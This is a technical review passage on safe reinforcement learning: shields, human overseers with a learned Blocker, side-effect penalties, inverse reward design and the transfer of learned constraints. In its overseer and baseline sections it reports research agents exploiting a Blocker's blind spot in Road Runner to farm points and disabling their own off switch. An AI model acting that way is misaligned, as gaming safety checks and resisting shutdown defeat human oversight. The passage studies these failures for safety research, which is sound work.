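An agent trained to follow a rule can still break it. A shield is a separate program that prevents this by controlling which actions reach the environment. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), designers supply a rule in temporal logic and a simplified model of everything the environment might do. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game against an environment that always makes the worst move the model allows. It finds every state from which the agent can avoid ever breaking the rule, and the shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the agent in those states.

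One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and up to 1 litre flows out. The valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. From 93 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would bring the level to 99, but from 94 it would reach 100. The algorithm worked out the 93-litre limit from the rule and the flow rates, so the designers did not have to specify it.

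A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the agent's choice if it is unsafe. Replacement also works with an agent that has already been trained. But an agent whose mistakes always get corrected may never learn to avoid them, so the shield has to stay permanently.

According to *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent and shield together never violate the specification. This guarantee is much stronger than a learned cost can give and also applies during training, but it holds only if the model is right. If a faulty valve let in 3 litres a second, a tank holding 93 litres could gain 9 litres in three seconds and overflow. Alshiekh and colleagues build this exception into the game by counting any behaviour the model rules out as a win for the agent.

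Rohin Shah described two later improvements to shields in the Alignment Newsletter. Greg Anderson and colleagues compute a shield for one policy at a time, which is easier than covering every possible state because a single policy visits few of them. Their agents earned high rewards in simple control tasks without violations, but the method required a safe starting policy written by hand. Nathan Hunt and colleagues extended shields to agents that receive only images, by adding an object detector to identify what is in the scene. The agent then stays safe as long as the detector makes few errors.

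Shah thinks the real challenge for such methods is handling fuzzy specifications. To write "leave a comfortable gap" in temporal logic, someone must first decide what counts as comfortable. He suggests that human feedback could help by gradually extending the set of states the agent may visit.

### Human overseers

Some dangers are easier to recognise than to define. A driving instructor can brake before a collision without a formula for a dangerous situation. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this kind of supervision on agents learning Atari games. The agents are primitive by today's standards, but the experiments show clearly what an overseer can and can't do.

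A person watched a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent's action was about to cause a catastrophe, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for the rest of training.

Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose events to treat as catastrophic. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, the rate fell from 50 deaths per 10,000 frames to one.

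Saunders and colleagues also trained agents with a large penalty for each catastrophe but no Blocker, and these agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this appears to happen because an agent that avoids the forbidden zone no longer experiences the penalty, so further training gradually erases what it learned. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30 per cent. A Blocker that stays in place can still block these actions when the agent forgets to avoid them.

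In Road Runner, an agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where it can earn more points than on the second. The first Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the corner and wait there for its pursuer, the Coyote. The Blocker apparently failed to detect the danger because the scene looked unlike its training examples. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, and the retrained Blocker reduced the death rate by a factor of 20. Agents can similarly exploit errors in a learned cost model.

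Human time is a more serious limit. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

seconds per decision × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about four and a half hours. The middle number was small because an untrained agent often attempts a catastrophe. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, that number rose to around 100,000. If it had been that high from the start, the overseer would have needed 110 days to collect the same 120 examples, so a more careful agent takes longer to supervise. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms that an agent reaches only after long training, the estimate was at least a year.

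The overseer also has to be able to act in time. The researchers chose all three catastrophes in these experiments because a player could avoid them at the last moment, but many real accidents result from a much earlier decision.

Recent work tries to reduce the burden by automating more of the overseer's job. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a second agent to decide when to intervene in a robot's actions, what correction to make and when to return control. A person can still take over as a last resort.

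### Penalties for side effects

An overseer still has to recognise each hazard. Side-effect penalties instead discourage the agent from making unnecessary changes of any kind. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an action leaves the agent less able to reach other states. The agent receives

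r − β × (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)

Here r is the task reward, s is the state after the action, and s′ is the baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. R(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to another state x, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). The sum covers all N states, and β sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose an agent has to cross a room with ten positions, and a vase stands in the way. The vase can be intact or broken, so there are 20 states. While the vase is intact, the agent can reach all of them. After breaking it, the agent can reach only the ten in which it is broken. The penalty is therefore β × 10/20, or half of β. If walking around the vase reduces the agent's reward by 2 points, the agent will take the detour whenever β is above 4.

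This agent would have a reason to spare vases without being told that they matter, even the vase in Safety Gym, to which the designers assigned no cost. The penalty can also allow irreversible changes that the task requires. For example, making an omelette requires breaking eggs, and a large enough reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking them.

Oddly, the formula penalizes breaking each further vase half as much as the one before, so breaking a tenth adds almost no penalty. With two vases, for example, breaking the first puts 20 of the 40 states out of reach, but breaking the second removes only another ten. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, possibly using human feedback, but then people have to say what matters after all.

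### Choosing the baseline

The penalty also depends on the state with which the agent's effects are compared, and the starting state is a natural choice. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent that compares the current state with the starting state has a reason to prevent it. In the experiments, that agent took the sushi off the belt.

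Measuring side effects against a world in which the agent never acted solves that problem but creates another. In a second grid world, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a moving belt before the vase reaches the end and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a side effect. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

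The baseline in the formula avoids both problems because it is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The full version also accounts for what would happen later from both states, so putting a vase on the belt counts as breaking it. With this baseline, relative reachability produced nearly the best possible behaviour in the sushi and vase worlds and in a third, where the agent had to avoid pushing a box into a corner.

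A related measure from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) did equally well. It gives the agent a set of extra reward functions besides its real one and penalizes actions that change how well the agent could do on them. The extra rewards don't have to describe anything people value. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that even randomly generated ones make an agent act conservatively, because most goals become harder to achieve once the agent has destroyed something.

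The original measure counts gains in ability as well as losses, which can matter for safety. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents that could disable their own off switch. When the baseline was a world in which the agent never acted, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for every change did not. But penalizing every change also discourages useful ones.

Doing nothing can be a harmful baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing would soon cause a crash. The agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because a crash would have made at least as much mess. Using "keep following the road" as the baseline would fix this case, but someone has to think of it, and it applies only to driving.

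Penalties on side effects can also miss harm that leaves no lasting trace. A minute after the tight lane change in the earlier example, both cars can reach every place they could have reached before it. A penalty that counts only irreversible changes would be zero, one that also counts delays would be small, and neither would account for the other driver's fright.

### Treating unfamiliar things as risky

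A reward function can work well wherever its designer tested it and still fail in a new environment. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the test environments, rather than as a complete statement of it.

In the standard example, a designer tests a robot on maps with dirt paths and grass, and writes a reward that makes it prefer the paths. The robot later encounters lava, which was on none of the maps. The written reward may contain a value for lava, perhaps zero by default, but that value never affected the robot's behaviour in testing. The designer would have seen the same behaviour with a value of −100, 0 or +100, so the robot treats all three as possible.

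The robot has to be cautious as well as uncertain to stay out of the lava. The average of the three values is zero, so a robot that maximised its expected reward would take a shortcut across the lava. A cautious robot could, for example, choose the route with the best worst case, which goes around it.

As Krakovna and colleagues point out, the method assumes that the written reward is correct in the environments where the designer tested it. If every test map had contained a vase and the reward had ignored it, the robot would infer that the designer didn't mind the robot smashing it. The robot must also perceive lava as something new and not mistake it for an odd patch of dirt. It would avoid a harmless novelty, such as a carpet, just as carefully, much as SafeQIL penalises any state the demonstrators never visited.

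### Who still has to know the constraint

Written rules, logic templates and shields all require someone to name the hazard in advance, though they save other work. With TTCT, people don't have to write a cost function for each sentence. With a learned template, they don't have to measure the exact limit, and a shield calculates how early the agent must act. But if the rule-writer forgets the vase, none of these methods will protect it. Chua and colleagues shift the work to whoever sorts the examples into good and bad. A human overseer only has to notice when the agent is about to hit the vase, which is much easier than thinking of it beforehand but takes a great deal of time.

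Of the methods here, only side-effect penalties and inverse reward design can protect a vase nobody has thought about, but they still depend partly on human judgement. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of the penalty weight β between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty in each grid world, and kept the one that performed best on a score that included safety. The agent had no access to this score, but the researchers needed it to choose β. Tuning the penalty this way in a new setting would require somebody who knows what counts as harm. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes to adjust the weight automatically while the agent acts, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but this still requires some way of recognising an undesirable outcome when it happens.

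The exact version of relative reachability is also impractical outside small grid worlds, because it compares every pair of states. Even if it could be computed for real traffic, it would do more to prevent irreversible damage, such as a broken vase, than to stop a car from frightening other drivers. Someone would still have to judge which manoeuvres other people find unacceptable.

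## Whether learned safety survives a change of task

Kim and colleagues argue that different tasks often share the same safety constraints. For example, a kitchen robot should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. This sharing is a main reason for learning a constraint. In the demonstrated task, a separate cost and a reward correction can explain the expert's behaviour equally well, but the two explanations differ in the behaviour they imply when the reward or the environment changes.

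### When a new reward outweighs the correction

Yue and colleagues illustrate the problem with two paths. In the original task, one path is worth 2 but passes through an unsafe state, while the other is worth 1 and is safe. The expert takes the safe path. To explain that choice, a reward correction must subtract more than 1 at the unsafe state. If it subtracts 1.5, the unsafe path is worth 0.5 and the agent prefers the safe one.

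In a new task, the unsafe path is worth 2.5 and the safe path 0.5. The same correction lowers the unsafe path to 1 and leaves the safe path at 0.5, so the agent takes the unsafe path. A hard constraint on the unsafe state would still rule that path out.

In the original task, the correction had to exceed a difference of 1 between the paths, but in the new task the difference is 2. Subtracting 3 would have worked in both. However, the demonstrations don't require such a large correction, since subtracting 1.5 already reproduces the expert's behaviour.

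Yue and colleagues also work through an example on a grid two squares wide and five long. The goal gives a reward of 10, the discount factor is 0.7, and a forbidden square lies on the shortest route. Just before that square, the agent can go straight on or step around it. With a correction of −3 on the forbidden square, going straight has a value of 1.9 and the detour 2.4, so the agent takes the detour. They then raise the goal's reward to 20 and add some randomness to the agent's movements in four squares. Going straight now has a value of 6.8 and the detour 4.0, so the agent enters the forbidden square.

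Even without the randomness, the higher reward would have been enough to outweigh the correction of −3. The direct route reaches the goal two steps sooner, so discounting reduces its reward less, and this advantage grows in proportion to the goal's reward. The correction offsets the advantage only until the goal is worth about 12.

### What the theorems guarantee

For hard constraints, Yue and colleagues prove that a cost function learned with ICRL prevents the agent from visiting any state-action pair that is in the unsafe region of both the old task and the new one. The learned cost must be accurate enough to be positive for every such pair. Because the budget is zero, the agent cannot visit any pair with a positive cost, however much the rewards change.

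They also prove when a reward correction fails. In the original task, the correction gives the expert's action a higher value than the unsafe one. New rewards or dynamics change both values, and if the unsafe action's value becomes the highest of all, the agent chooses it. In the small grid, the detour's lead was 0.5. The value of going straight then rose by 4.9 and the value of the detour by only 1.6, so going straight overtook the detour. A correction that creates a large lead can survive modest changes, but nobody can tell whether the lead is large enough without knowing the new task.

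The guarantee for costs depends on how Yue and colleagues define the unsafe region. It contains only actions that would have earned more reward than the expert's, since only those need a constraint to explain why the expert avoided them. Suppose a third path in the original task crosses a pit and is worth 0. The expert has no reason to take it, so a cost of zero on the pit is consistent with the demonstrations. If the path is worth 3 in the new task, the pit is outside the overlap and the guarantee does not cover it. A reward correction could miss the pit for the same reason. The theorem therefore covers only prohibitions that the agent has already learned.

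### Soft constraints

With a soft constraint, the size of the learned cost matters, and a change in the dynamics can make it too small. Yue and colleagues show this on the same grid. Without discounting, which scales all the figures equally, the forbidden square has a true cost of 1 and the budget is 0.8. The learner assigns the square a cost of 0.85, which explains why the expert avoids it, since 0.85 is over the budget.

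In the new environment, an agent that tries to enter the square succeeds only 90 per cent of the time. The expected learned cost of the direct route falls to 0.765, which is within the budget, but its expected true cost is 0.9. The direct route therefore satisfies the learned constraint but violates the true one.

Changing the reward does not have this direct effect, because the expected cost of a given policy does not depend on the reward. Yue and colleagues conclude that new dynamics can undermine both learned costs and corrections when the constraint is soft, while new rewards directly undermine only corrections. In one gridworld, they set a budget of 0.015 and raised the goal's reward from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.2. The correction was safe up to a reward of 1.4 and unsafe from 1.6, while the learned cost was safe throughout.

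Their formal guarantee for soft constraints is narrower than this experiment might suggest. It applies only if the dynamics stay the same and every policy that was optimal in the old task remains optimal in the new one. A new goal will usually violate the second condition. The agent then has to compare routes that did not matter in the original task, and the learned cost may be inaccurate for them.

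### Conditions for near-optimal transfer

An agent could stay safe in a new task by avoiding everything the expert did not do, but it would probably achieve very little. Yue and colleagues therefore also ask when an agent with a transferred hard constraint can earn close to the highest permitted reward. Their theorem assumes that the true constraint is the same in both tasks, that the agent's objective includes a bonus for randomness, and that every policy visits each permitted state with some minimum frequency.

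Under these assumptions, the loss is small if the old and new dynamics are similar and the learned cost produces nearly optimal behaviour when combined with the new reward under the old dynamics. The similarity of the dynamics matters more when the learned cost is inaccurate.

The theorem is useful mainly as a qualitative guide, because its constants are very large. For a grid of 49 squares with eight possible moves, a discount factor of 0.7, rewards of at most 1 and a randomness bonus with a weight of 1, the bound multiplies any loss under the old dynamics by more than 100 trillion.

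### The price in samples

Learning a cost that transfers better may take more data. Yue and colleagues derive upper bounds on the number of samples each method needs to reach an accuracy ε. With S states, A actions and a maximum reward of r_max, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the bounds are

reward correction: 4γ²r_max²SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

ICRL: γ²σ²SA / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²)

The powers of 1 − γ make the ICRL bound larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is about 11 at γ = 0.7, 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99. The bound is larger because ICRL has to estimate how much more reward each action would earn than the expert's to decide which of the avoided actions need a cost. The constant σ grows as the smallest nonzero difference of this kind shrinks, so hazards that offer only slightly more reward raise the bound further.

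These are upper bounds for one sampling scheme, in which the learner can query any state and action as often as needed and see what the expert would do there. A better analysis or sampling scheme could reduce either bound, so they do not prove that ICRL needs 100 times as much data at γ = 0.9.

### Four gridworlds and a running robot

Yue and colleagues tested both methods on four 7-by-7 grids with forbidden squares. In the original environments, the agent moved at random 5 per cent of the time and the goal was worth 1. In the new ones, it moved at random 10 per cent of the time and the goals were worth 2, 7, 7 and 15. The correction method learned faster in the original environments, but its corrections led to unsafe policies in the new ones. With the costs learned by ICRL, violations fell to zero and rewards approached the expert's. The results are averages over three random seeds.

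These new tasks were very similar to the old ones. Only the goal carries a reward, so raising it from 1 to 15 multiplies the reward function by 15, which does not change the best route. The learned corrections were mostly within half a point of zero, so the larger rewards easily outweighed them. This is a serious practical weakness, because a designer who switched from measuring reward in euros to cents could make a safe agent unsafe. But the experiment provides little evidence about transfer to a different goal, where the agent would have to cross parts of the grid that the expert never used.

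The appendix adds one continuous task, the HalfCheetah robot with a forbidden region behind it. Yue and colleagues changed the task by multiplying the rewards by 1.1 and adding random noise to the robot's observations. The correction again learned faster at first but failed to prevent violations after the change, while the learned cost transferred better. They ran three seeds and report the results only as training curves.

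The reward and the observations changed together, so it is hard to tell which change caused the failure. The correction method was IRL-Base from Hugessen and colleagues. If Yue and colleagues kept its usual rescaling of rewards, the rescaling should have cancelled most of a uniform 10 per cent increase, and the noise in the observations would be the likelier cause.

### Reusing the correction as a constraint

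In the two-path example, the agent adds the old correction, unscaled, to the new reward. Hugessen and colleagues would instead reuse the correction as a cost with a new multiplier λ. In the example, that cost is 1.5 at the unsafe state, with a budget of zero. The unsafe path is then worth 2.5 − 1.5λ and the safe path 0.5, so the agent prefers the safe path again for any λ above 4/3.

The Lagrangian method can find such a multiplier automatically. If λ starts at 1, which reproduces the old correction, and the step size is 0.1, each round on the unsafe path raises λ by 0.15. After three rounds, λ reaches 1.45 and the agent switches to the safe path. On the small grid, where the goal's reward rose to 20, λ would have to exceed about 1.92.

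The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose ICRL learned a cost of 1 at the unsafe state with a multiplier of 1.5. If someone reused both numbers in the new task as a fixed penalty, they would subtract 1.5 from the unsafe path, exactly as the correction did, and the agent would take that path. The four combinations are:

| What the agent learned | Reused as a fixed penalty | Reused as a constraint with a budget of zero |
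|---|---|---|
| Correction of −1.5 | Takes the unsafe path | Takes the safe path |
| Cost of 1 with a multiplier of 1.5 | Takes the unsafe path | Takes the safe path |

The theory of Yue and colleagues compares the top left cell with the bottom right one. They define the correction method as one that maximises the corrected reward, so their theorem about it is sound. But the difference in this example comes entirely from how the agent uses the learned function, not how it learned it. The same applies to the poor transfer of learned penalties in the experiments of Lindner and colleagues, who also added the penalties to the new reward.

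Work on known constraints also suggests that the multiplier should change with the task. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained policy optimisation, notes that penalty methods often need coefficients that are large or chosen for the problem. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026), an agent explores a grid with holes that it should avoid. When the cost assigned to the holes was reduced, the agent needed a larger penalty weight to get similar results.

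Reusing the correction as a constraint brings back the multiplier that Hugessen and colleagues had removed, but much of their simplification remains. Because the cost function is fixed, the new task is an ordinary constrained problem, and the agent doesn't have to adjust the cost, the multiplier and the policy at the same time.

### What reuse requires

Someone has to set a budget for the new task, which is hard for a soft constraint if the scale of the learned function is unknown. The agent also has to train again with a constrained algorithm. In the two-path example, the agent took the unsafe path three times while λ was rising, so this training needs a simulator or a high initial λ.

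The learned function must also be zero on permitted behaviour and positive on forbidden behaviour. A correction that explains the expert's behaviour perfectly may meet neither requirement, because it can be a bonus on the safe path instead of a penalty on the unsafe one. A bonus of 1.5, converted to a cost, is −1.5 on the safe path and zero on the unsafe path. Both paths are then within a budget of zero, so λ does not rise and the agent takes the unsafe path.

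Small positive costs on permitted steps cause a different problem. Suppose the learned function assigns 0.05 to every ordinary step. No moving agent can then meet a budget of zero, so λ grows without limit. A budget of 1 allows a demonstrated route of 20 steps, but in the new task it rules out a safe route of 60 steps, which costs 3. Changing λ cannot solve this, because λ scales the costs of safe and unsafe steps equally.

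IRL-Plus discourages negative costs and any cost on the expert's steps, but a new task may take the agent through permitted states that the expert never visited. The learned function can be positive there just because the agent visited those states during training. Learning an explicit cost does not remove this risk, because the demonstrations contain no direct evidence about those states.

A learned cost may also be unsuitable for a system with different dynamics, even if it is enforced correctly. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that a learned constraint depends partly on the dynamics under which the expert acted.

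More varied demonstrations can help with this. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) reports that rewards can transfer to new dynamics if the demonstrations come from sufficiently different dynamics. The method first collects demonstrations under each available set of dynamics, then chooses the ones that should most reduce uncertainty about the expert's reward. This significantly reduced the number of demonstrations needed. But the guarantee is for new dynamics, so it doesn't cover the two-path example, which fails because of a new reward.

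### Tests on new objects and surfaces

The closest existing test of Hugessen and colleagues' proposal is an earlier method, transferable constraint learning (TCL). In *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, Jang, Song and Park (2023) learn a total reward from demonstrations and split it into a task reward and a remainder. They let the task reward explain as much of the expert's behaviour as possible, so that the remainder contains mainly the constraint. In a new task, they treat the remainder as a cost, fit a new multiplier, and set the limit to the highest learned cost of any step in the demonstrations.

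This limit could allow for the small costs in the previous example. If every demonstrated step has a cost of 0.05, the limit is 0.05 per step, so a longer safe route is still acceptable. However, the training objective enforces the limit only on average, so when costs vary, low-cost steps can offset a high-cost one.

In one simulated task, a robot carried an object on a tray without letting it tilt by more than 15 degrees. Jang and colleagues trained each method on 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object and then tested it with other objects. TCL reached the goal without a violation in up to 89.1 per cent of trials. ICRL had performed about as well as TCL with the original object and similar start and goal positions, but its success rate dropped sharply with new objects. TCL also had the lowest violation rates in two other tasks, following a wall and wiping a curved surface.

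These results show that a function learned as part of a reward can transfer well when the agent reuses it as a constraint. It even did better than a cost learned with ICRL, although ICRL was given the task reward and TCL was given only the features that reward could depend on. But TCL, unlike IRL-Plus, removes task-specific parts from the learned function. In a separate test on 100 simple reaching problems, TCL's learned constraint was almost uncorrelated with the true task reward, while the other methods' constraints were highly correlated with it. Transfer therefore seems to depend on what the function contains as well as how the agent uses it.

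TCL also failed on harder constraints in a later study, *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025). These constraints depend on the order of events. One requires an agent to avoid red regions at all times and blue regions until it has reached a green one. Like the health-point rule in the TTCT experiments, this rule cannot be expressed by a cost based only on the current position. The ILCL method searches for a formula in temporal logic and then trains an agent to obey it.

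"Learning the cost of constraint violation for safe reinforcement learning" compares its method with five others, including ICRL, TCL and the method of Kim and colleagues, on four tasks with new layouts, surfaces or angles. In the new environments, agents trained with the other methods broke the true rule in more than 85.9 per cent of episodes. The exception was a reward-learning method in the wiping task, whose agent often got stuck at the start.

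ILCL had the lowest violation rates, but it still broke the rule in 63.3 per cent of episodes when a robot had to insert a peg into a hole tilted at a new angle. Most of these violations were slight. Cho and colleagues found that only 11.2 per cent of the trajectories that obeyed one formula ILCL had learned for this task broke the true rule. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from the Lagrangian training, which did not fully enforce a roughly correct rule.

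### An experiment that could settle the dispute

None of these studies separates how an agent learns a safety function from how it reuses that function. A decisive experiment would fill in all four cells of the table above. Researchers would learn a correction and a cost from the same demonstrations, with the same underlying reinforcement learning algorithm, and reuse each one both as a fixed penalty and as a constraint. They would decide in advance how to set the budget and use the true cost only to measure the results.

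They should also change the reward scale, the goal location and the dynamics one at a time. Changing only the reward scale would be too easy a test for a constraint, as the gridworlds show. The new goals should lead through permitted areas that the demonstrators never visited, because a learned function is most likely to forbid too much there. An agent with the true cost function would provide the standard for both violations and reward.

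If the correction and the cost performed equally well as constraints, Hugessen and colleagues would be right that learning the simpler function loses nothing. If the cost remained safer, or let the agent earn more reward without extra violations, that would be a reason to learn it separately despite the extra samples required. The gridworlds of Yue and colleagues would be an easy place to start, since their code is public and the main addition would be training agents with the learned corrections as constraints.

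## What demonstrations can and cannot reveal about constraints

A learned safety function can protect an agent in a new task only if it covers the hazards the agent meets there. The transfer theorems do not establish whether an agent can learn all the prohibitions from an expert's behaviour. This question matters for reward corrections as much as for costs.

### Costs that fit the demonstrations

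Most algorithms settle on one of the many cost functions that can explain the same behaviour, but Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe the whole set, which they call the feasible cost set. They judge each action by its reward advantage, meaning the extra total reward the expert would earn by taking that action once and then carrying on as usual. For a hard constraint, the set follows three rules:

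- An action that the expert takes has a cost of zero.
- An action that the expert never takes, although it would earn more reward, has a positive cost of any size.
- An action that the expert never takes, and that would earn no more reward, has a cost of zero.

The first two rules follow from the assumption that the expert is optimal and obeys the constraint. The third is a convention, because a positive cost on an unprofitable action would fit the demonstrations just as well. Yue and colleagues keep only the costs needed to explain the expert's behavior.

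Suppose a hospital porter shows a robot how to take laundry to a ward, and always uses the main corridor.

| Route to the ward | Reward | Actually forbidden? | What the demonstrations imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating theatre | 10 | Yes | Forbidden |
| Main corridor | 8 | No | Permitted |
| Courtyard | 5 | No | Nothing |
| Basement tunnel, which floods | 4 | Yes | Nothing |

The porter knows about the flooding but had no reason to use the tunnel, so that knowledge didn't affect the route. The courtyard and the tunnel could each be permitted or forbidden, so four lists of forbidden routes fit the demonstrations. More recordings of the same trip wouldn't rule out any of them.

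Suppose the robot has to reach a storeroom and can get there only through the tunnel, worth 9, or the courtyard, worth 6. If it learned the shortest of the four lists, it takes the tunnel, but if it learned the longest, which bans everything the porter didn't do, it has no permitted route.

An avoided route that offers the same reward as the expert's is a borderline case. Yue and colleagues treat such a route as evidence of a constraint in an illustration, but not in their formal definition. The formal definition is easier to defend, because a person with two equally good routes may use the same one every day out of habit.

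Demonstrations reveal less about soft constraints than about hard ones. If an unused action would have earned more reward, the expert must have used the whole budget, since otherwise the expert could have taken that action at least occasionally. But to draw conclusions about single actions, Yue and colleagues have to assume that the expert never randomises, which is a strong assumption because the best policy under a soft constraint often mixes actions.

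One study tested six ways of exploring four gridworlds with hidden forbidden squares. Its own method, PCSE, needed the fewest samples. PCSE concentrates on policies with high reward, because that is where constraints can affect behaviour. In two of the four grids, however, the learned constraint never fully matched the true one, even though the agents' rewards and costs approached the expert's. The missing squares made no difference to the expert's best route, so the gap comes from the demonstrations and better exploration can't fill it.

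### Banning everything the expert did not do

The opposite error, penalizing states that are permitted, is common in practice. A learner with a randomness bonus visits every reachable state at least occasionally, so ICRL tends to put a cost on every state that the expert did not visit. Kim and colleagues limit this by pooling demonstrations of several tasks that share a constraint. A state that one expert had no reason to visit may lie on another expert's route, which shows that it is permitted. New tasks can also expose hazards that earlier experts had no reason to approach, because an expert may now avoid a state even though entering it would earn more reward.

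Their algorithm trains a separate policy for each task, but it learns only one cost function, which has to distinguish the learners from the experts across all the tasks together. They tested it on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through, at a cost of 1 per step. Ten tasks led from two starting points to the ten cells along the right-hand edge. The published maps divide the maze into 100 cells, 36 of them walls, and comparing them cell by cell gives these errors:

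| How the constraint was learned | Open cells wrongly marked as wall, out of 64 |
|---|---|
| From one task | 15 |
| Ten separate networks, averaged | 16 |
| Ten separate networks, banning a cell if any of them does | 33 |
| One network trained on all ten tasks | 0 |

None of the four missed a real wall. The one-task network wrongly marked seven of the ten goal cells, which would have made most of the other tasks impossible. Combining separate networks didn't help, because each was trained as if no one had demonstrated the other nine experts' routes, and averaging preserves a mistake that most of them share. The exact counts depend on the confidence threshold used to draw the maps, but the difference between zero and 15 is large.

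Ten tasks were enough here partly because their goals covered a whole side of a small maze. Kim and colleagues show that recovering an arbitrary cost function exactly may require as many different experts as there are state-action pairs. The cost function has one unknown value per pair, and an expert exactly at the constraint's limit supplies one equation in those values. A 100-cell maze with four possible moves per cell would need 400 such optimal experts.

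They regard exact recovery as too ambitious and offer a weaker guarantee. If the tasks are a random sample from some distribution and there are enough of them, the learned constraint leads to nearly the experts' reward and safety, on average, on new tasks from that distribution. In a hospital, this guarantee would cover the usual deliveries but give little assurance about a rare trip to the storeroom, because one flooded robot in a thousand trips barely changes the average.

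### When failure is already unavoidable

Even an expert who visited every safe state would not show whether each state they avoided violates the constraint or only makes a violation inevitable. Consider a car travelling towards a wall at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second. A car with speed v and deceleration a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so this one needs 400/10 = 40 metres. If it is 30 metres from the wall and can't steer around it, it hasn't crashed yet but can no longer avoid crashing.

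Control engineers distinguish the failure set, which contains the states that violate the constraint, from the backward reachable tube, which also contains every state from which failure is unavoidable. For the car, the failure set is contact with the wall. The tube also includes heading towards the wall at 20 metres per second from 30 metres away. A competent driver never enters either, so nobody can tell from the driving alone whether the rule was "don't hit the wall" or "don't get closer than your stopping distance".

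*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* proves that the two rules have exactly the same best policies, since any policy that enters the tube goes on to fail. It also proves that, under ideal conditions, the first round of ICRL marks exactly the tube. The argument compares how often the learner and the expert visit each state:

1. Before it has a constraint, a learner with a randomness bonus visits every state with some probability.
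2. An expert with the same bonus visits every state outside the tube with some probability, but never enters the tube.
3. A perfect classifier scores each state by the ratio of the learner's visits to the expert's. Inside the tube the expert's visits are zero, so the ratio is infinite. Everywhere else it is finite.

Step 2 assumes that the classifier doesn't over-ban. A real driver leaves many safe roads unused, and a classifier would mark some of those as forbidden too. The theorem therefore describes the best that ICRL could do.

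The researchers checked this with a simulated car that had to get past a round obstacle. One version could change its speed and direction sharply and the other could not. They ran the multi-task algorithm of Kim and colleagues on about 200 combinations of start and goal, and separately computed the true tubes with a numerical solver. For the agile car, the learned constraint was close to the obstacle. For the sluggish car, both the learned constraint and the tube were visibly larger, because that car had to start turning earlier. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to parts of the map that the demonstrations barely covered. They also suggest that the distinction had gone largely unnoticed because earlier experiments often used agile robots, for which the tube and the failure set are nearly the same.

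### Changing the brakes

Modifying the car changes the tube but doesn't move the wall. Suppose new brakes let the car decelerate at 8 metres per second squared. It can now stop from 20 metres per second in 25 metres, but the learned constraint still requires 40, so the agent is safe but slower than it needs to be.

Suppose instead that the brakes wear down and slow the car by only 4 metres per second every second, so it needs 50 metres to stop. The learned constraint still classifies a distance of 45 metres as safe, although the car can no longer avoid the wall. The consequences depend on how the agent uses the constraint. If it retrains in the worn car with a budget of zero, it learns to brake by the 50-metre point, because braking later would take it into the forbidden zone. But a monitor that checks only the current state wouldn't intervene until the car was 40 metres from the wall, which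 is ten metres too late.

Retraining happens to produce exactly the right rule in this straight-line example. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* argues that with more complicated dynamics, an agent that retrains under another vehicle's tube may avoid more states than necessary, and sometimes no policy can satisfy the old constraint. Transfer works best from an agile system to a less agile one, because the agile system's tube is close to the true failure set.

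As a possible remedy, the researchers propose collecting demonstrations from several vehicles, learning a constraint for each, and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. They have not tested this. With the 40-metre and 25-metre cars, it would still leave a forbidden zone of 25 metres, because the zone can't be smaller than the best brakes in the data require.

### Why a zero budget may not be enough

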